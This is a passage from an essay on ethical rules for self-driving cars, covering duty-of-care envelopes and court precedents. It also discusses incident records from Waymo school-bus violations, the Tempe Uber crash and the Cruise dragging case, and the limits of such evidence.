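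D'Amato and colleagues define zones around the car to turn the principles into software. The *collision envelope* is the car's outline plus a margin for uncertainty. The larger *duty-of-care envelope* is the minimum distance the car must keep from others, which depends on factors such as speed, weather and road surface. When a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road and braking alone can't prevent a collision, the car crosses the double yellow line if the opposite lane is empty, then returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits the pedestrian.

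The first answer settles the kind of conflict between staying in the lane and sparing a person that GenEth's six cases left as a tie. The second is more controversial. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, one of the group, argues that people who follow the rules should not be drawn into a conflict that someone else created, and that no car can reliably calculate who would be hurt in each possible crash. These are good reasons not to swerve into oncoming traffic. But the duty-of-care envelope is larger than the collision envelope, so a car can breach its duty to an oncoming driver without touching anyone. Taken literally, the requirements would make the car hit the pedestrian rather than pass too close to the other vehicle. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious envelope removes evasive options, so a great deal depends on how wide the designers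 make it.

The proposal also conflicts with the view of most experts who judged the slow-cyclist case. It requires the car to stay behind the cyclist because no collision is imminent and the double line is an explicit rule. If a developer thinks a rule is pointless, D'Amato and colleagues would have them raise it with regulators. This keeps the decision public, although the passenger will still miss the meeting.

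D'Amato and colleagues' method itself generalises from precedents. A Texas court held that a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane to some degree, where that is prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. They infer that the same goes for pedestrians and other fallen objects. That is surely right, and it shows how a court's stated reason can be used to extend a ruling to a new kind of road user. The supply of such decisions is limited, however, because few traffic violations reach an appeal court and a ruling holds only in its own state.

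The duty to remain stopped for the school buses is explicit, so under the principles, concern for the flow of traffic could not override it. The principles would not have helped on 12 January, when the car received a false answer about the facts.

The Tempe case is less clear. The duty of care covers a pedestrian anywhere on the road, but the car plans around what it can reasonably expect others to do. If its designers consider crossing away from a crosswalk unreasonable, they will repeat Uber's mistake.

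The requirement most relevant to the San Francisco case is that if perception fails when a collision is imminent, the car must assume that the hazard is still there. A car that followed this rule would have continued to allow for the pedestrian after losing track of her. But it would first have had to detect that its perception had failed, and the Cruise car had registered only a side impact. The proposal also has cars end some evasive manoeuvres in a "minimal risk condition", which the Cruise car was trying to reach when it pulled over. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

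### The limits of incident records

Three sets of incidents are too few to show which kind of failure is most common, and they are not a random sample. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, so this kind of mistake leaves evidence that many others do not. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report, and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

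Companies also control much of the information. The day after the San Francisco crash, Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at impact. Its first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, even though more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging when the company began briefing regulators and the media. Exponent's report is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

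Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January, while news reports in November gave 19 and six. The Atlanta count starts in May 2025, before the software release that Waymo blames, so some of those violations may have had another cause.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of encounters. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says that its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and do so better than human drivers. If that means 2,000 a week, the 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault, spread over about seven weeks, amount to one per roughly 1,200 encounters. But Waymo's figure does not distinguish buses with their stop arms out from buses moving in traffic, for which cars do not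 have to stop.

It can also be hard to tell whether an incident counts as a failure. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad reports the company's statement that the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10, and that by the company's own model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23. The car may well have reacted better than a person would, but that doesn't show it was going slowly enough beforehand. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and NHTSA is examining how the car is meant to behave around schools, including its speed.

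These files don't record successful transfer, because nobody files a report when a car stays stopped for a bus with an unfamiliar pattern of lights or gives way to a kind of road user it has never encountered. Even if uneventful trips were recorded, they would be weak evidence, since a car may stop for a bus just because the vehicle in front has stopped.
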